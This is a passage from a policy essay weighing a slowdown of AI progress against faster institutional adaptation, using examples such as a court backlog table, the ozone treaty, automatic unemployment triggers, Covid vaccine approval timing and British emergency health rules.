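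Rivalry between countries may allow much less time than that. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project puts the leading country four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and estimates that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. The EU took more than three years to pass the AI Act, so a country that slowed down alone could lose its lead long before its legislature had finished one major law. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that the danger from such a race depends on market structure, resource limits and institutions as well as on the technology. If so, a binding agreement between the rivals could change the best pace for each of them.

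Rivalry between countries is a weaker objection to limits on how people *use* AI at home. A court that restricts the length of AI-written motions does not give another country the lead in research. Governments can also apply such limits only where an institution is struggling, but they need to know in advance which institutions will struggle.

Enforcing a speed limit on technology would also give officials power. If they can decide when the most valuable technology in the world may advance, they could favour friendly companies or their own army. Gan's comparison of the proposals suggests that they would have less discretion in enforcing rules on how companies divide their computing power than in enforcing a ceiling on catastrophic risk. Inspectors can check the division of computing power fairly objectively, although it is hard to tell safety research from research that makes AI more capable.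 A risk ceiling is more open to abuse because nobody can measure catastrophic risk directly, so assessors would have to rely on judgement.

An international limit would need a stronger international authority. MacAskill and Moorhouse think great powers might create one to manage rapid technological change, and warn that AI could help a world government's constitution last for an extremely long time. If it did, a badly designed authority would do lasting damage to self-government, which a slowdown is partly meant to protect. An expiry date and a right of appeal would reduce the danger, but only if courts stayed strong enough to enforce them.

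### Raising the adaptation rate

The court that faced three times as many cases shows how the two remedies compare. New cases rose from 1,000 a year to 3,000, and the court could add capacity for 200 more each year. Its backlog when it catches up depends on both speeds:

| | Court adds 200 cases a year | Court adds 400 cases a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New cases triple over 2 years | 8,000 waiting | 3,000 waiting |
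| New cases triple over 4 years | 6,000 waiting | 1,000 waiting |

If the number of cases takes twice as long to rise, the backlog is a quarter smaller. Doubling the court's rate of expansion cuts the backlog by more than 60 per cent, because the court catches up in the fifth year instead of the tenth. Faster expansion does better here because the number of cases eventually stops rising, and slowing the rise would matter more if it never stopped. Doubling a court's rate of expansion may also cost far more than delaying a product.

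Speeding up institutions could also make rapid technological change safer. If better preparation lowers *k* in the invented formula from 0.2 to 0.05, the safest transition takes five years instead of ten, and its total risk falls from 4 per cent to 2 per cent. People who want rapid progress therefore also have a reason to fund judges and regulators.

Institutions can adapt faster if experts are already in place when a problem appears. The 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer has standing panels of scientists and engineers. When they report new evidence, member countries can vote to tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, without ratifying a new treaty. Each country still has to ratify an amendment to add a new chemical, so quick decisions stay within limits that governments accepted earlier. A similar treaty for AI would work less well if important changes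 kept falling outside the categories it covered.

Legislatures can also decide in advance what should happen if a certain condition is met. American law extends unemployment benefits automatically in states where unemployment rises above set levels. A similar law could give a court temporary judges whenever its average waiting time passed nine months. Legislators would debate the principle once, before an emergency, and the money for the judges would arrive without another vote.

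Automatic rules depend on choosing the right trigger. In March 2020, automatic halts briefly stopped trading on American stock markets four times, as regulators had planned. But the halts of August 2015 made it harder to price many funds. Waiting time is a fairly safe trigger for a court because it measures the burden directly. Computing power used to train a model is a riskier trigger because developers can make models more capable in other ways, and already have.

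AI could help governments do their work. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend building tools for forecasting, negotiation and advice now, so that officials are already using them when change speeds up. They also want governments to remove rules that make it needlessly hard to use advanced AI. Work on new areas of law, such as who may own resources in space, could start before the questions become urgent. These steps would require little compared with a worldwide pause, and most would be useful even if AI progress slowed.

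The tools would not help officials who couldn't judge the output. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to improve people's reasoning overall, but warn that rapid change could make it harder to choose between conflicting advice from AI systems, even when much of it is accurate. Hartzog and Silbey fear that an institution that relied on AI for every decision could lose the skills it needs to check the advice.

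### What a faster decision leaves out

Some delays in government are waste, while others let people take part. A delay in 2020 may have been partly both. The American drug regulator held the key meeting on the first Covid vaccine almost a month after the company had announced its trial results, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a rule requiring at least 15 days' public notice may have contributed.

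Public notice of the meeting gives outsiders time to prepare and object. They would lose that chance if the regulator abolished the notice to save time. The regulator could instead have announced a provisional date before the results were ready, and cancelled the meeting if the vaccine had failed. The public would have had the same notice, and the wait for the vaccine would have been shorter. Institutions can often speed up a decision better by doing necessary steps at the same time than by leaving them out.

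AI can shorten other steps with little loss of legitimacy. A legislature can use it to translate a bill, summarise submissions and find conflicts with existing law in hours instead of weeks, as long as people check the results. But AI can't similarly shorten the time a tenants' group needs to hear about the bill, meet, agree on a position and persuade a senator. The experiments with AI mediators had the same limit, since people still needed time to think and respond.

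MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that two countries' AI negotiators might exchange secrets, reach a deal and then forget everything except the result. This could produce agreements that human diplomats would never reach, because neither government would have to reveal its secrets to the other. But citizens would have no record of what their side gave up or why. That might be acceptable for a technical agreement on inspections that a parliament then debates. It would be much harder to defend for a decision about who pays taxes or who may sue, since the losers are entitled to reasons they can challenge.

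A temporary rule lets a government act quickly and seek consent afterwards. During the Covid pandemic, British ministers could bring emergency health rules into force immediately, but the rules lapsed unless Parliament approved them within 28 days, not counting recesses. In practice, Parliament sometimes debated rules that ministers had already replaced. In those cases, its approval came too late to affect what people were allowed to do, even though every step had followed the law.
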